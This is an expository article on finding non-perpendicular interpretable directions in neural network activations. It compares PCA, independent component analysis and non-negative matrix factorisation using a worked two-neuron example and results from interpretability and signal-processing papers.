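# Non-orthogonal interpretable bases: independence, non-negativity and sparsity as ways to choose the directions that describe a neural network

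## Activations, directions and why the axes need not be perpendicular

A non-orthogonal interpretable basis is a set of directions in a neural network's internal space that people can name and that need not be perpendicular. Researchers look for such directions because the individual numbers a network computes seldom mean anything on their own. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the area of AI research that explains what a network does from its internal computations. Its tools come from statistics, signal processing and neuroscience, and most are decades old.

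### What a layer computes

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and outputs another. A language model does this for every token, the word or part of a word at one position in the text. The list that a layer outputs for one token, or for one whole input, is an activation vector. A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and each position in the list corresponds to an axis of that space, loosely called a neuron. In a language model, d is in the thousands.

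A neuron is easier to interpret when it carries only one feature, meaning a quantity that the network is thought to represent, such as "this text is about law". Some neurons in image classifiers come close, responding to a curve that faces one way and to little else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes such neurons as rare in large language models, where a single neuron often responds to several things with no evident connection. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter test for polysemanticity, which requires that changing the neuron's value also shift the network's behaviour on both of the concepts in question.

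Part of the explanation is that many layers have no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that act on the embeddings by M⁻¹, the network computes exactly what it did before, although the axes have changed. Much the same is true of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) adds its output. In such spaces, an axis is no more likely than any other direction to have a meaning. In the hidden layers of a transformer's multilayer perceptrons, however, the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. This makes the axes matter to the computation and encourages features to line up with them, though many still do not.

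The example used from here on is a layer with two neurons and two features. When the first feature is on, it adds (1, 0) to the activation vector. The second adds (0.707, 0.707), a vector of the same length at 45° to the first. These vectors are the features' write directions. Each feature is on in 10% of inputs, independently of the other and always at strength 1. The layer therefore produces only four activation vectors: (0, 0) in 81% of inputs, (1, 0) in 9%, (0.707, 0.707) in 9%, and (1.707, 0.707) in the 1% where both features are on.

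The first neuron in this layer is polysemantic because its activation is 1 for one feature and 0.707 for the other. The layer has as many neurons as features, so a different network could have given each feature its own neuron. We therefore can't infer from polysemantic neurons that a layer has more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues make the same point about real networks, citing a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemanticity can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

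### Dictionary and code

To look for better axes, one collects activation vectors from many inputs, say n of them, and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix X with d rows. Then one looks for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

X ≈ AS

The columns of A are directions in the activation space and form the dictionary. Each column of S is the code for one input, which lists how much of each direction the input's activation vector contains. In the miniature case, the dictionary we want to find has the columns (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), and the code consists of zeros and ones. A dictionary with d linearly independent directions is a basis in the strict sense, while one with more than d directions is called overcomplete.

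In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) express clustering, principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders as the same problem, minimising the squared difference between the data and the product. They write that the methods "only differ in their constraints".

The constraints have to do all the work, because the quality of the reconstruction cannot settle which dictionary is right. Take any invertible matrix R with as many rows as the dictionary has directions. Then

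(AR)(R⁻¹S) = A(RR⁻¹)S = AS

so the dictionary AR with the code R⁻¹S rebuilds the data exactly as well as A and S did. Some choices of R are harmless: they shuffle the order of the directions, or stretch one direction and shrink its coefficients to match. Most choices mix the directions together. In the miniature case, setting R = A⁻¹ turns the dictionary into the two neurons and the code into the activation vectors themselves, with a reconstruction error of zero, and nobody has learned anything. More data would not help, since the identity holds for any number of columns.

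Choosing a dictionary also requires a prior, which is an assumption about the code made before seeing the data. The dictionary is identifiable if the prior and the data together determine it up to harmless changes in order, scale and, where the prior allows it, sign. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concept extraction as a question of identifiability. Two accounts of the hidden concepts can imply the same distribution of activation vectors and still assign different concepts to a given vector. Squires and Ravikumar also point out that this matters outside statistics, because editing a network by raising one coefficient changes its activations differently depending on which dictionary is used.

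### Principal component analysis

The oldest and most familiar way to pick the axes is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average activation vector and finds the direction along which the data vary most. It then repeatedly adds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those already chosen, until it has d directions. No search is needed, because these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvalues give the variance along each direction. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) explains that requiring perpendicular axes makes this solution so easy to compute. PCA also assumes that directions of large variance are the interesting ones.

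For the miniature case one can do the calculation by hand. A feature that is on with probability 0.1 has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Because the two features are independent, their contributions simply add, and the covariance matrix is 0.09 times

| | neuron 1 | neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **neuron 1** | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **neuron 2** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The angle θ of the leading eigenvector satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 0.5 / (1.5 − 0.5) = 1, so θ = 22.5°. The other axis must be perpendicular to it, at 112.5°. The features lie at 0° and 45°, so neither PCA axis matches a feature. The main axis is halfway between the two features and carries 85% of the variance.

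The codes make the failure plainer. (The coefficients below are measured from zero; subtracting the average shifts them all by a constant.)

| Features on | Share of inputs | Activation vector | Code on the write directions | Code on the PCA axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 81% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| first only | 9% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.924, −0.383) |
| second only | 9% | (0.707, 0.707) | (0, 1) | (0.924, 0.383) |
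| both | 1% | (1.707, 0.707) | (1, 1) | (1.848, 0) |

The leading PCA coefficient is 0.924 whichever of the two features is on, so it indicates how many features are active but not which. Steering the network by adding one unit along the leading PCA axis would increase each feature by 0.541.

PCA has still done what it is designed to do. Its two coefficients are uncorrelated, and no single direction describes the data with a smaller squared error than its first. But uncorrelated coefficients are not necessarily independent. In the last column of the table, a second coefficient of 0.383 or −0.383 means that the first must be 0.924, while a second coefficient of 0 means that the first is either 0 or 1.848. The covariance matrix does not capture this dependence. Shlens uses data with oblique axes as one of his two examples of PCA failing, and compares the method to exploring a town by driving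 down its longest road and then turning only at right angles.

Even if the features were perpendicular, variance alone might not identify them. If the second feature's direction were (0, 1) instead, the data would have the same variance in every direction, and any pair of perpendicular axes would be as good as any other. Whitening deliberately creates this situation by changing coordinates so that the data are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. It prepares the data for methods that use more than variance.

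### Writing a feature and reading it

When the axes are not perpendicular, a feature needs two directions, one for writing it and another for measuring it. Suppose we measure the first feature in the miniature case by projecting the activation vector onto its write direction, (1, 0). When only the second feature is on, the projection gives 0.707 instead of 0. When both are on, it gives 1.707 instead of 1.

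The remedy is to project onto a different vector, one that is perpendicular to the *other* feature's write direction and gives exactly 1 on the feature's own. For the first feature that vector is (1, −1):

- (1, −1) · (1, 0) = 1
- (1, −1) · (0.707, 0.707) = 0

For the second it is (0, 1.414), whose dot product is 0 with (1, 0) and 1 with (0.707, 0.707). These two vectors, the rows of A⁻¹, are the read directions. The read and write directions are the same only when the write directions are perpendicular and have length 1. This is always true in PCA, so the distinction never comes up there.

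Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the same geometry with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. In general, the product of one feature's read direction with another's write direction is the interference between them, which is how much the presence of the second distorts the measurement of the first. These products must be small for accurate reading, but the write directions need not be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all the write directions point nearly the same way and each feature's read direction is nearly perpendicular to its own write direction, yet every feature is readable.

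Such arrangements require longer directions. Both read directions in the miniature case have length 1.414, so they magnify any noise in the activations by that factor. Garg and colleagues prove that if all read and write directions must have length close to 1, near-perfect reading requires each feature's read and write directions to coincide and different features to be almost perpendicular.

Confusing the two sets of directions leads to practical mistakes. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a feature from activation vectors, gives a read direction. Adding that direction to the activations to strengthen the feature can also change other features. In the miniature case, adding (1, −1) raises the first feature by 2 and lowers the second by 1.414. The distinction also resolves a question about sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to measure each unit and another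 to write it back. People had wondered which set held the "true" feature, and Garg and colleagues answer that a feature has both a read direction and a write direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that features are directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In Elhage and colleagues' version, each feature has a direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The features may be highly nonlinear functions of the input, but the activation vector must be a linear function of the features. The main argument for the hypothesis is that networks consist largely of linear maps, so a later layer can pick out a feature stored this way in a single step.

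Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence of such sums in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They fed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. The pattern held across ten further examples, but did not appear when they added the raw pixels instead.

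Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Published counterexamples are evidence against the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several language models represent numbers along a spiral when they add. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, so no single coefficient can measure it. The weak version is well supported but nearly impossible to refute.

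Whether a feature appears to be linearly represented can also depend on how it is defined. One case in the survey is a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for distinguishing black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes on the same network for distinguishing "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99%. Anyone who had tested only for colour would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, and it seems wise to read every dictionary with that in mind.

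### More features than dimensions

Oblique directions were an arbitrary choice in the miniature case, but they are necessary when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Mutually perpendicular directions are always linearly independent, and a space with d dimensions can contain at most d linearly independent directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more than d features by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular.

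Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were on most of the time, the network learned perpendicular directions for the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

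Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, shows that when two neighbouring features are both on, projecting onto one feature's direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. For two features that are not neighbours, the angle is 144° and the projection drops to 0.19, which is a much larger error. No choice of read directions can remove every such error. To read m features exactly, the m × m table of products between read and write directions would have to be the identity matrix, which has rank m, but the table's rank cannot exceed d, which is smaller than m. The scheme works only because the features are rarely on together, so there is little interference on most inputs.

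The trade-off improves greatly in high dimensions, because a space of d dimensions holds exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k of m features are on at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature linearly to a fixed accuracy, and that this is close to the minimum. Their construction uses random directions. With it, a million features with at most five on at once fit into about 5,700 dimensions, with every reading off by less than half a unit. Allowing ten at once takes four times as many dimensions. If the features can be read nonlinearly, the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to k rather than k², so representing features linearly takes fewer dimensions than making them linearly readable.

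It is thus well established that networks could use superposition on a large scale, but Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since methods built to undo superposition can return interpretable directions even when there is no superposition. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler alternative, in which there are no more features than dimensions but the feature directions don't line up with the neurons. The miniature case is an example of this. Under either possibility, the researcher has to find non-perpendicular directions, and reconstruction error cannot identify them.

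Three priors on the code are common. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the coefficients are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) assumes that coefficients are never negative, so directions add up without cancelling. Sparse coding, along with the sparse autoencoders that now dominate work on language models, assumes that most coefficients are zero for any one input. In the miniature case, the code on the write directions satisfies all three assumptions, while the PCA code violates all three. A rival approach starts from a mechanistic hypothesis about how the network computes, rather than an assumption about how its activation vectors are distributed. For instance, Bushnaq and colleagues choose each axis by its effect on the next layer.

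## Independence: how independent component analysis fixes the axes

PCA gave the miniature layer coefficients that are uncorrelated but not independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes whose coefficients are independent. If independent quantities generated the data, this stricter requirement nearly always leaves only one set of axes, which need not be perpendicular. Signal-processing researchers developed ICA in the 1980s and early 1990s to separate mixed recordings.

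### Independent is stronger than uncorrelated

Two random quantities y₁ and y₂ are independent if their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities:

p(y₁, y₂) = p₁(y₁) p₂(y₂)

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, then for any two functions h₁ and h₂, the average of h₁(y₁)h₂(y₂) equals the average of h₁(y₁) times the average of h₂(y₂). Being uncorrelated only requires this when h₁(y₁) = y₁ and h₂(y₂) = y₂.

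Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, use four points to show that uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. Let (y₁, y₂) be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0), each with probability 1/4. Both variables average 0 and their product y₁y₂ is always 0, so they are uncorrelated. But they are dependent, because y₂ must be 0 whenever y₁ is 1. If they were independent, the average of y₁²y₂² would equal the product of the averages of y₁² and y₂², but the first is 0 and the second is 1/4.

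If we rotate the axes by 45°, the points become (±0.707, ±0.707). All four sign combinations are equally likely, so the new coordinates are independent. The correlation is zero on both the original and the rotated axes, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### The model

Hyvärinen and Oja introduce ICA through the cocktail-party problem. Two people speak at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. The weights are unknown and depend on where the speakers stand. To recover the voices, it is enough to assume that they are statistically independent at each moment.

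In general, the model is

x = As

where x is the observed vector, s lists the independent sources, and A is a square, invertible matrix that stays the same for every observation. Applied to a neural network, x is the activation vector, s is its code and A is the dictionary. The matrix of read directions, W = A⁻¹, recovers the sources as s = Wx. The basic model has no noise term. It doesn't require the researcher to know how the sources are distributed, but they must not follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve.

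*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines ICA as a search for the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the outputs. This definition does not refer to true sources, so it also covers data that no linear transformation can make fully independent. ICA software still returns d components for such data, so the fact that it returns components is not evidence that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources.

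### Whitening leaves only a rotation

The first step is to subtract the average activation vector. The second is to whiten the data. If Q holds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and the diagonal matrix Λ its eigenvalues, the whitened data are

x̃ = QΛ^(−1/2)Qᵀx

This formula rotates the data onto the PCA axes, divides each coefficient by its standard deviation, and rotates back. It also changes the mixing matrix, from A to a new matrix Ã = QΛ^(−1/2)QᵀA. Since a source's scale is arbitrary, we can let every source have variance 1. Then

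I = E[x̃x̃ᵀ] = Ã E[ssᵀ] Ãᵀ = ÃÃᵀ

where E[·] is the average over inputs. A matrix that gives the identity when multiplied by its own transpose is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The unknown matrix A had d² free entries, while a rotation has only d(d − 1)/2. In 1,000 dimensions that is a reduction from 1,000,000 to 499,500, and Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening "solves half of the problem of ICA". In two dimensions, only a single angle is left to find.

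For the miniature layer, the whitening matrix works out to

| | neuron 1 | neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **whitened coordinate 1** | 3.08 | −1.28 |
| **whitened coordinate 2** | −1.28 | 5.63 |

Multiplying the two write directions by this matrix gives (3.08, −1.28) and (1.28, 3.08), which are perpendicular and equally long. The layer's four possible activation vectors, which were the corners of a slanted rhombus, are now the corners of a square. The square's rotation is still unknown, and the covariance matrix cannot determine it because that matrix is the identity at every angle.

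### The least Gaussian projection

ICA finds the angle from the shape of the distribution. Projecting the whitened data onto a unit vector w gives a weighted sum of the sources, y = z₁s₁ + … + z_d s_d, where the squared weights add up to 1. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian distribution. Even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either quantity alone. So the least Gaussian projection should be one that contains only a single source.

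The central limit theorem describes sums as the number of terms grows without limit, so applying it to a mixture of only two sources is a heuristic. In *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, Pavan and Miranda (2018) discuss it alongside Cramér's 1936 theorem, which states that a finite sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if every variable in it is Gaussian. A mixture of independent non-Gaussian features can therefore be close to Gaussian but never exactly Gaussian.

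The classical measure of distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis:

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²

It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for a flat distribution such as the uniform, and positive for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails. A feature that is usually off and occasionally strong has positive excess kurtosis. For independent sources, excess kurtosis is additive, and multiplying a source by z multiplies its kurtosis by z⁴. With two sources, therefore,

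kurt(y) = z₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + z₂⁴ kurt(s₂), with z₁² + z₂² = 1

Sharing the weight between the sources makes the fourth powers small. If both kurtoses are positive, as they are here, this function peaks exactly where one weight is 1 or −1 and the other is 0. At those points the projection equals one of the sources.

After centring and scaling to variance 1, each feature in the miniature layer equals −1/3 when off and 3 when on. The average fourth power is 0.9 × (1/3)⁴ + 0.1 × 3⁴ = 8.11, and subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of 5.11. A direction 45° away in whitened space weights each feature by 0.707, whose fourth power is 1/4, so its excess kurtosis is 5.11/4 + 5.11/4 = 2.56.

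| Angle from the first feature's axis, in whitened space | Excess kurtosis of the projection |
|---|---|
| 0° (first feature) | 5.11 |
| 15° | 4.47 |
| 30° | 3.19 |
| 45° | 2.56 |
| 60° | 3.19 |
| 75° | 4.47 |
| 90° (second feature) | 5.11 |

The two PCA axes happen to lie exactly 45° from the features in whitened space. By this measure, they are the layer's two most Gaussian projections.

### Better measures than kurtosis

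Kurtosis is easy to compute but sensitive to outliers, because raising values to the fourth power lets a few extreme observations dominate the result. Along the leading PCA axis of the miniature layer, the 1% of inputs with both features on account for 58% of the average fourth power. A sample of 300 inputs would contain about three of these, and a single faulty measurement could contribute more than all three combined.

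Kurtosis can also be zero for a distribution that isn't Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja consider such cases very rare, but it can happen with on-off features. A feature that is on with probability p has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which falls to zero when p is about 21%. Features that are on between 21% and 79% of the time have negative kurtosis, which isn't a problem because the method uses the absolute value.

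Negentropy avoids this second problem. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, meaning that it is the least predictable. Negentropy is the shortfall from that maximum:

J(y) = H(y_gauss) − H(y)

where H is entropy and y_gauss is a Gaussian variable with the same variance as y. It is never negative, and it is zero only for a Gaussian. It also turns the heuristic about sums into a proper argument. If the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, their mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when they are fully independent, equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Choosing the rotation with the greatest total negentropy is then the same as making the outputs as independent as possible.

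The drawback is that computing entropy requires an estimate of the whole distribution. In practice, researchers use an approximation:

J(y) ∝ (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable and G is a function that grows slowly. A common choice is G(u) = log cosh u, which behaves like u²/2 near zero and like |u| for large values, so outliers have far less influence than under a fourth power. For the miniature layer, the average of log cosh is 0.280 along either feature's axis and 0.341 and 0.301 along the two PCA axes. A Gaussian gives 0.375. The features are again the farthest from it.

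### FastICA

Hyvärinen and Oja use an algorithm called FastICA to find these directions. For one component it works as follows, with g standing for the derivative of G (for log cosh, g is the hyperbolic tangent) and g′ for the derivative of g:

1. Choose a random unit vector w.
2. Compute w⁺ = E[x̃ g(wᵀx̃)] − E[g′(wᵀx̃)] w.
3. Divide w⁺ by its length to get the new w.
4. Stop if the old and new vectors point along the same line, so that their dot product is almost 1 or −1. Otherwise return to step 2.

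The algorithm has no step size to tune and converges very fast. Its speed is easiest to explain for the kurtosis version, where g(u) = u³. Step 2 then cubes each source's weight in the projection and multiplies the result by that source's kurtosis. The two features in the miniature layer have equal kurtosis, so only the cubing matters. If w starts 30° from the first feature, the next three steps bring it to 10.9°, 0.41° and 0.00002°. If w starts at exactly 45°, however, the two weights stay equal and w does not move. The algorithm would then stop and return a PCA axis, although the slightest disturbance would send w towards one feature or the other.

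To find more than one component, the algorithm must prevent its vectors from converging on the same source. It can find the vectors one at a time, subtracting from each new vector its projections onto the earlier ones after every step. Or it can update all the vectors together and make them perpendicular at the end of each round, which keeps errors in the first components from accumulating in the later ones.

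### Perpendicular only in whitened space

FastICA makes its vectors perpendicular in whitened space, but the corresponding axes in activation space are oblique. For the miniature layer, it returns the unit vectors (0.924, −0.383) and (0.383, 0.924). Multiplying them by the inverse of the whitening matrix gives (0.3, 0) and (0.212, 0.212), which lie at 0° and 45°, the same angles as the features' write directions. Whitening stretched the space by different amounts in different directions, and undoing it restores the original angle between the axes.

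Perpendicularity in whitened space thus means that the code's coefficients are uncorrelated, while the directions in activation space can be at any angle. Multiplying the whitened vectors by the whitening matrix, instead of its inverse, gives the read directions. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) apply ICA to language models and keep the read and write directions as two separate matrices, a reading map and a writing map.

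### Comon's theorem

Comon's main theoretical result says when independence is enough to recover the sources. Pavan and Miranda give this version. Let s be a vector of mutually independent sources, of which none is constant and at most one is Gaussian. Let y = Ms for some invertible matrix M. Then the following three statements are equivalent:

- The entries of y are pairwise independent.
- The entries of y are mutually independent.
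- M = DP, where D is an invertible diagonal matrix and P is a permutation matrix.

In ICA, M is the product WA, the mixing followed by the attempted unmixing. The last statement means that each output is one source multiplied by a non-zero number. So any W that makes the outputs independent, even only in pairs, recovers the sources up to order, scale and sign. In dictionary terms, A is identifiable. This result still assumes that the sources themselves are mutually independent, not just independent in pairs.

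The proof depends on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then any variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian or constant. In ICA, a non-Gaussian source therefore cannot contribute to two independent outputs.

The theorem allows one Gaussian source because, once the outputs are uncorrelated, a source can appear in more than one output only if another source does too. With two sources, M is a rotation apart from scaling, so either all four of its entries are non-zero and both sources appear in both outputs, or each output contains only one source. If the first source is non-Gaussian, it cannot appear in both outputs, so the second source is separated too, whatever its distribution.

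Two Gaussian sources leave nothing to work with. After whitening, their joint density is

p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is perfectly round, and every rotation produces another pair of independent Gaussian coordinates. More data would only show more precisely how round it is. The damage is limited to the Gaussian sources, though. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that if a few non-Gaussian components sit in a space otherwise filled with Gaussian noise, searching for non-Gaussian directions still finds them.

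The theorem also covers the 21% feature, whose kurtosis is zero. Kurtosis is one of a series of statistics called cumulants, which starts with the mean, the variance and a measure of skewness. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) explains that the Gaussian is the only distribution whose cumulants are all zero beyond some point in the series. A non-Gaussian source therefore always has a nonzero cumulant somewhere after the variance, although a particular algorithm may use one that is zero. The 21% feature, for instance, is strongly skewed.

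### What independence does not settle

ICA does not determine the order, scale or sign of its components. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving each source variance 1, which is why the directions recovered above have length 0.3 and the corresponding code takes the values −1/3 and 3 instead of 0 and 1. The sign ambiguity is more awkward for interpretation, because ICA could equally return (−0.3, 0), with a coefficient that drops sharply when the feature turns on. A researcher can flip each component so that its longer tail is positive, but this convention does not follow from independence.

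Standard ICA also finds at most d directions because A is square, so it could not recover the toy network's five features, which form a pentagon in two dimensions. Overcomplete versions of ICA can find more than d directions, but they require further assumptions.

Real features may not be independent. For example, "this text is in French" and "this text is in German" seldom occur together. Suppose that the miniature layer's two features never occur together, and that each is still on in 10% of inputs. Their correlation is then −0.11, and their directions in whitened space are 83.6° apart, so no pair of perpendicular axes can match both. ICA would be off by a few degrees here, and by more if the features were more strongly correlated.

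Ribot and colleagues prove that the sources need not be fully independent. Pairwise mean independence is enough, which means that knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of any other, though it may change its spread. This allows sources that tend to be large at the same time but have unpredictable signs. If the expected value of even one source is allowed to depend on one other, A generally can't be identified from any single higher-order cumulant.

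Under the weaker assumption, non-Gaussian sources are no longer enough to fix the axes. In the four-point example, the coordinates are mean independent both before and after the 45° rotation, so identifying the right axes requires a stronger condition, such as full independence. If only fourth-order cumulants are used, the kurtoses of the sources must all differ. In the paper's simulations, enforcing full independence on sources that lacked it could make the estimates worse. The paper's result doesn't help with the correlated French and German features, because mean-independent sources are always uncorrelated.

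### Edges in natural images

The founding demonstration that independent components can be interpretable came from vision research. Hubel and Wiesel had shown that many cells in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to lines and edges at a particular position and angle. To explain this, Horace Barlow had proposed that the brain might be recoding images so that its feature detectors are as statistically independent as possible. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, tested whether independence alone would produce line and edge detectors.

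They took four photographs of natural scenes with trees and leaves, and cut out 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels. Each patch was a vector of 144 brightness values. After whitening the patches, they trained a one-layer network that passed each output through an S-shaped function, and maximised the joint entropy of the results. This procedure, called infomax, minimises the mutual information between the outputs when the S-shape matches the distributions of the sources. It uses no information about edges or about which pixels are next to each other.

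They compared the result with two other transformations that also decorrelate the outputs. The PCA filters were wave patterns covering the whole patch. The filters from symmetric whitening, the formula given earlier, each picked out one pixel against its surroundings. Most of the ICA filters were localised edge detectors. Bell and Sejnowski's conference paper on the same experiment, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, reports 106 oriented filters, 37 small checkerboard patterns and one filter for overall brightness. Average kurtosis was 10.04 for the ICA outputs, against 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for symmetric whitening.

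Since all three sets of outputs were uncorrelated, the edges must come from statistics beyond correlation. Training that started from random weights or unwhitened data gave qualitatively the same results. The kurtosis figures are weaker evidence because the S-shaped function already favours outputs with a sharp peak and long tails. It is still disputed whether the edges are due to independence or to sparsity. Bell and Sejnowski did not show that the outputs were truly independent, and they warn that an exact ICA solution may not exist and that the algorithm might not find it if it does.

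The experiment also shows how reading a component differs from writing it. The filters, which are the patterns that measure the components, were localised. The corresponding basis functions, which are the patterns that the components add to the image, had an orientation but spread across the patch. When Bell and Sejnowski used images that other researchers had already whitened and smoothed, the basis functions became localised as well. A component's appearance therefore depends partly on preprocessing and on whether one draws its filter or its basis function.

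The edge filters counted as interpretable because they resembled cells that neuroscientists already knew. Hyvärinen and Oja describe a 1998 experiment in which Vigário and colleagues arranged some of the sources of the signal themselves. They recorded the magnetic field around a person's head with 122 sensors, asked the person to blink, move their eyes sideways and clench their teeth for up to 20 seconds, and placed a digital watch a metre away. FastICA returned separate components for the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and the watch, and two for the clenching, which seemed to correspond to two sets of muscles.

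## Non-negativity: how adding without cancelling yields parts

ICA coefficients can be negative even when a feature is absent. In the miniature layer, for example, each feature had the value −1/3 when off. A negative value is odd for a feature like "this text is about law", since a text can't be about law to a negative degree. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers anywhere, and it doesn't assume that the features are independent.

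NMF starts with a matrix X that has no negative entries, whose columns are the activation vectors, and looks for two other matrices without negative entries:

X ≈ WH, with W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

W is the dictionary, and its columns are called factors. H is the code. This W corresponds to A in X ≈ AS and is unrelated to the matrix of read directions in ICA. The researcher chooses r, the number of factors, and usually minimises the squared difference between X and WH. The factors are seldom perpendicular, because two non-negative vectors have a dot product of zero only if no neuron contributes to both.

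### Updates that only multiply

Finding the best H is easy when W is fixed, and vice versa. Finding both together is much harder, so NMF algorithms alternate between the two and may reach a solution that is only locally optimal. Gradient descent, which moves every entry slightly in the direction that reduces the error, could push some entries below zero. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, choose step sizes that prevent any entry from becoming negative.

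The gradient of half the squared error with respect to H is WᵀWH − WᵀX. For factor k and input j, a gradient step is therefore

H_kj ← H_kj − η_kj [(WᵀWH)_kj − (WᵀX)_kj]

where η_kj is the step size. If we set η_kj = H_kj / (WᵀWH)_kj, the first term in the brackets cancels the old value of H_kj, which leaves

H_kj ← H_kj × (WᵀX)_kj / (WᵀWH)_kj

The same reasoning gives the rule for W:

W_ik ← W_ik × (XHᵀ)_ik / (WHHᵀ)_ik

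Everything on the right-hand side is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so an entry that starts positive cannot become negative. If the reconstruction is already perfect, both ratios equal 1 and nothing changes.

Lee and Seung prove that these steps never increase the error, although they are not small and could be expected to overshoot. They construct a simpler function that equals the error at the current H and is at least as large everywhere else. The update moves H to the minimum of this function. The error at the new H is at most the function's value there, which is at most its value at the old H, which equals the old error.

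As an example, we can fix W to the miniature layer's two write directions, (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), and encode the activation vector (1, 0), starting from the code (0.5, 0.5). The first update gives (0.586, 0.414) and the second gives (0.667, 0.354). The code approaches the right answer, (1, 0), slowly. After a hundred updates, the second coefficient is still about 0.01. Because each update multiplies the entries by positive factors, a positive entry never becomes exactly zero, and an entry that is already zero stays zero.

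### Faces and their parts

Lee and Seung made NMF well known in 1999 with an experiment on faces. They factorised 2,429 hand-aligned frontal photographs, each 19 × 19 pixels, into 49 factors. The factors looked like parts of faces, with several versions of mouths, noses and eyes. PCA on the same photographs gave patterns that covered the whole face, as did vector quantisation, which represents each photograph by a single prototype. Hoyer reproduced the NMF result on the same photographs in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004).

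NMF learns parts because it can't correct one factor by subtracting another. PCA can start with a rough whole face and then remove what doesn't fit, but in NMF, whatever a factor adds to a pixel stays there. If a pixel is zero in some image, an exact factorisation can't use any factor that is positive at that pixel to reconstruct the image, so zeros in the data lead to zeros in both the dictionary and the code. A factor covering the whole face is therefore useful only for faces that match it everywhere, while a factor covering just a mouth can contribute to many different faces.

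NMF also worked on text. With 200 factors, it grouped related words together from the counts of 15,276 words in 30,991 encyclopaedia articles. The word "lead" had a high weight in two factors, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel", and another with "person", "rules" and "law". Ideally, a dictionary would separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron in the same way.

However, NMF does not always find parts, even in faces. Hoyer also ran it on a second collection of faces, which were less well aligned, and got whole-face patterns, as Li and colleagues had before him. NMF produced round blobs, instead of the edges that ICA had found, on patches of natural images prepared in a way that resembles processing in the retina. Lee and Seung had not claimed that non-negativity would be enough to find parts in more complicated images.

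### A cone around the data

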